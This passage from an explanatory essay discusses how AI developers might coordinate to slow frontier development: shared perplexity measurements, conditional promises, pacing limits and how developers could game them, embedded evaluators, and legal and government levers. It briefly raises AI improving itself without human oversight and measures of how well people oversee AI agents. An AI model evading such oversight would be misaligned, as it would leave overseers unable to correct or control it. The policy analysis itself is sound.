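There is better evidence that one firm's contribution can prompt another's. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements of how well successive models predict text, although he knew they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing them despite this and quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that it was more than Anthropic had shared. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as responding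 in kind.

Employees may also spread good practices between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers have good exit options of their own and a company that loses them over safety can't easily replace them.

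### A promise that starts when others join

A company that fears slowing down alone could promise to slow down only once enough rivals have made the same promise. Many treaties similarly take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. In the table above, a developer that makes such a promise never ends up delaying alone. It would still gain by secretly breaking the promise, so somebody has to be able to check that it complies.

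Pachocki's proposal comes close to this. Developers would adopt common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross one until people had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model might reach 6. A limit of 7 would allow the first model but not the second. Researchers also report this measure as pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

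A company can stay within this limit and still build a much stronger model. After the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. On a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

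As Lorica explains, Anthropic objects that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to work harder on this second stage, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then leap ahead when the limit rose. Kaplan still values loss as a research tool and wants to work with other companies on shared measures. He wants any limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

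Companies might also manipulate the metric. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being nearly as useful as a model that broke it. They think a perplexity limit would help somewhat, but less than other proposals for slowing down, and would include it only alongside other measures.

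Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first would reveal a developer that kept its loss constant but handed most of its research to AI. The figures come from the company, so they are much more useful if embedded evaluators can confirm them. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

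Rivals may also need the government's permission to cooperate. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing with each other to hold back products, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

### Customers, governments and the law

A large market can make safety a condition of entry, as the EU does. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, because a company that refuses the condition loses access to the market. The condition works least well for models that a company doesn't sell. The proposed speed limit concerns models used inside the laboratory, where a developer could run a powerful system for months before releasing it to customers.

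Governments can also use their spending to influence AI developers, for example by buying only from those that accept outside testing. CSIS notes that the US government works with most of the leading AI companies, so they already need sound security practices. But governments can also use their spending to push for fewer restrictions. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan had also recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules.

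A law applies even to companies that would decline to sign a voluntary agreement. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and he wants the government to be able to block training or releases. Legislators have so far preferred lighter rules. California only asks developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, and New York removed a requirement to use them from its law after fierce opposition. But Illinois approved a bill in 2026 that requires outside evaluation, which would make one of the companies' voluntary promises a legal duty.

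National law does not stop foreign developers from continuing. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would keep restricting chip exports while seeking an understanding with China. How long American companies can wait without falling behind depends on their lead. If they are six months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of that lead, and a 75-day wait for each of three generations would use up all of it unless Chinese developers waited too. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the two countries had not agreed on a common pace.
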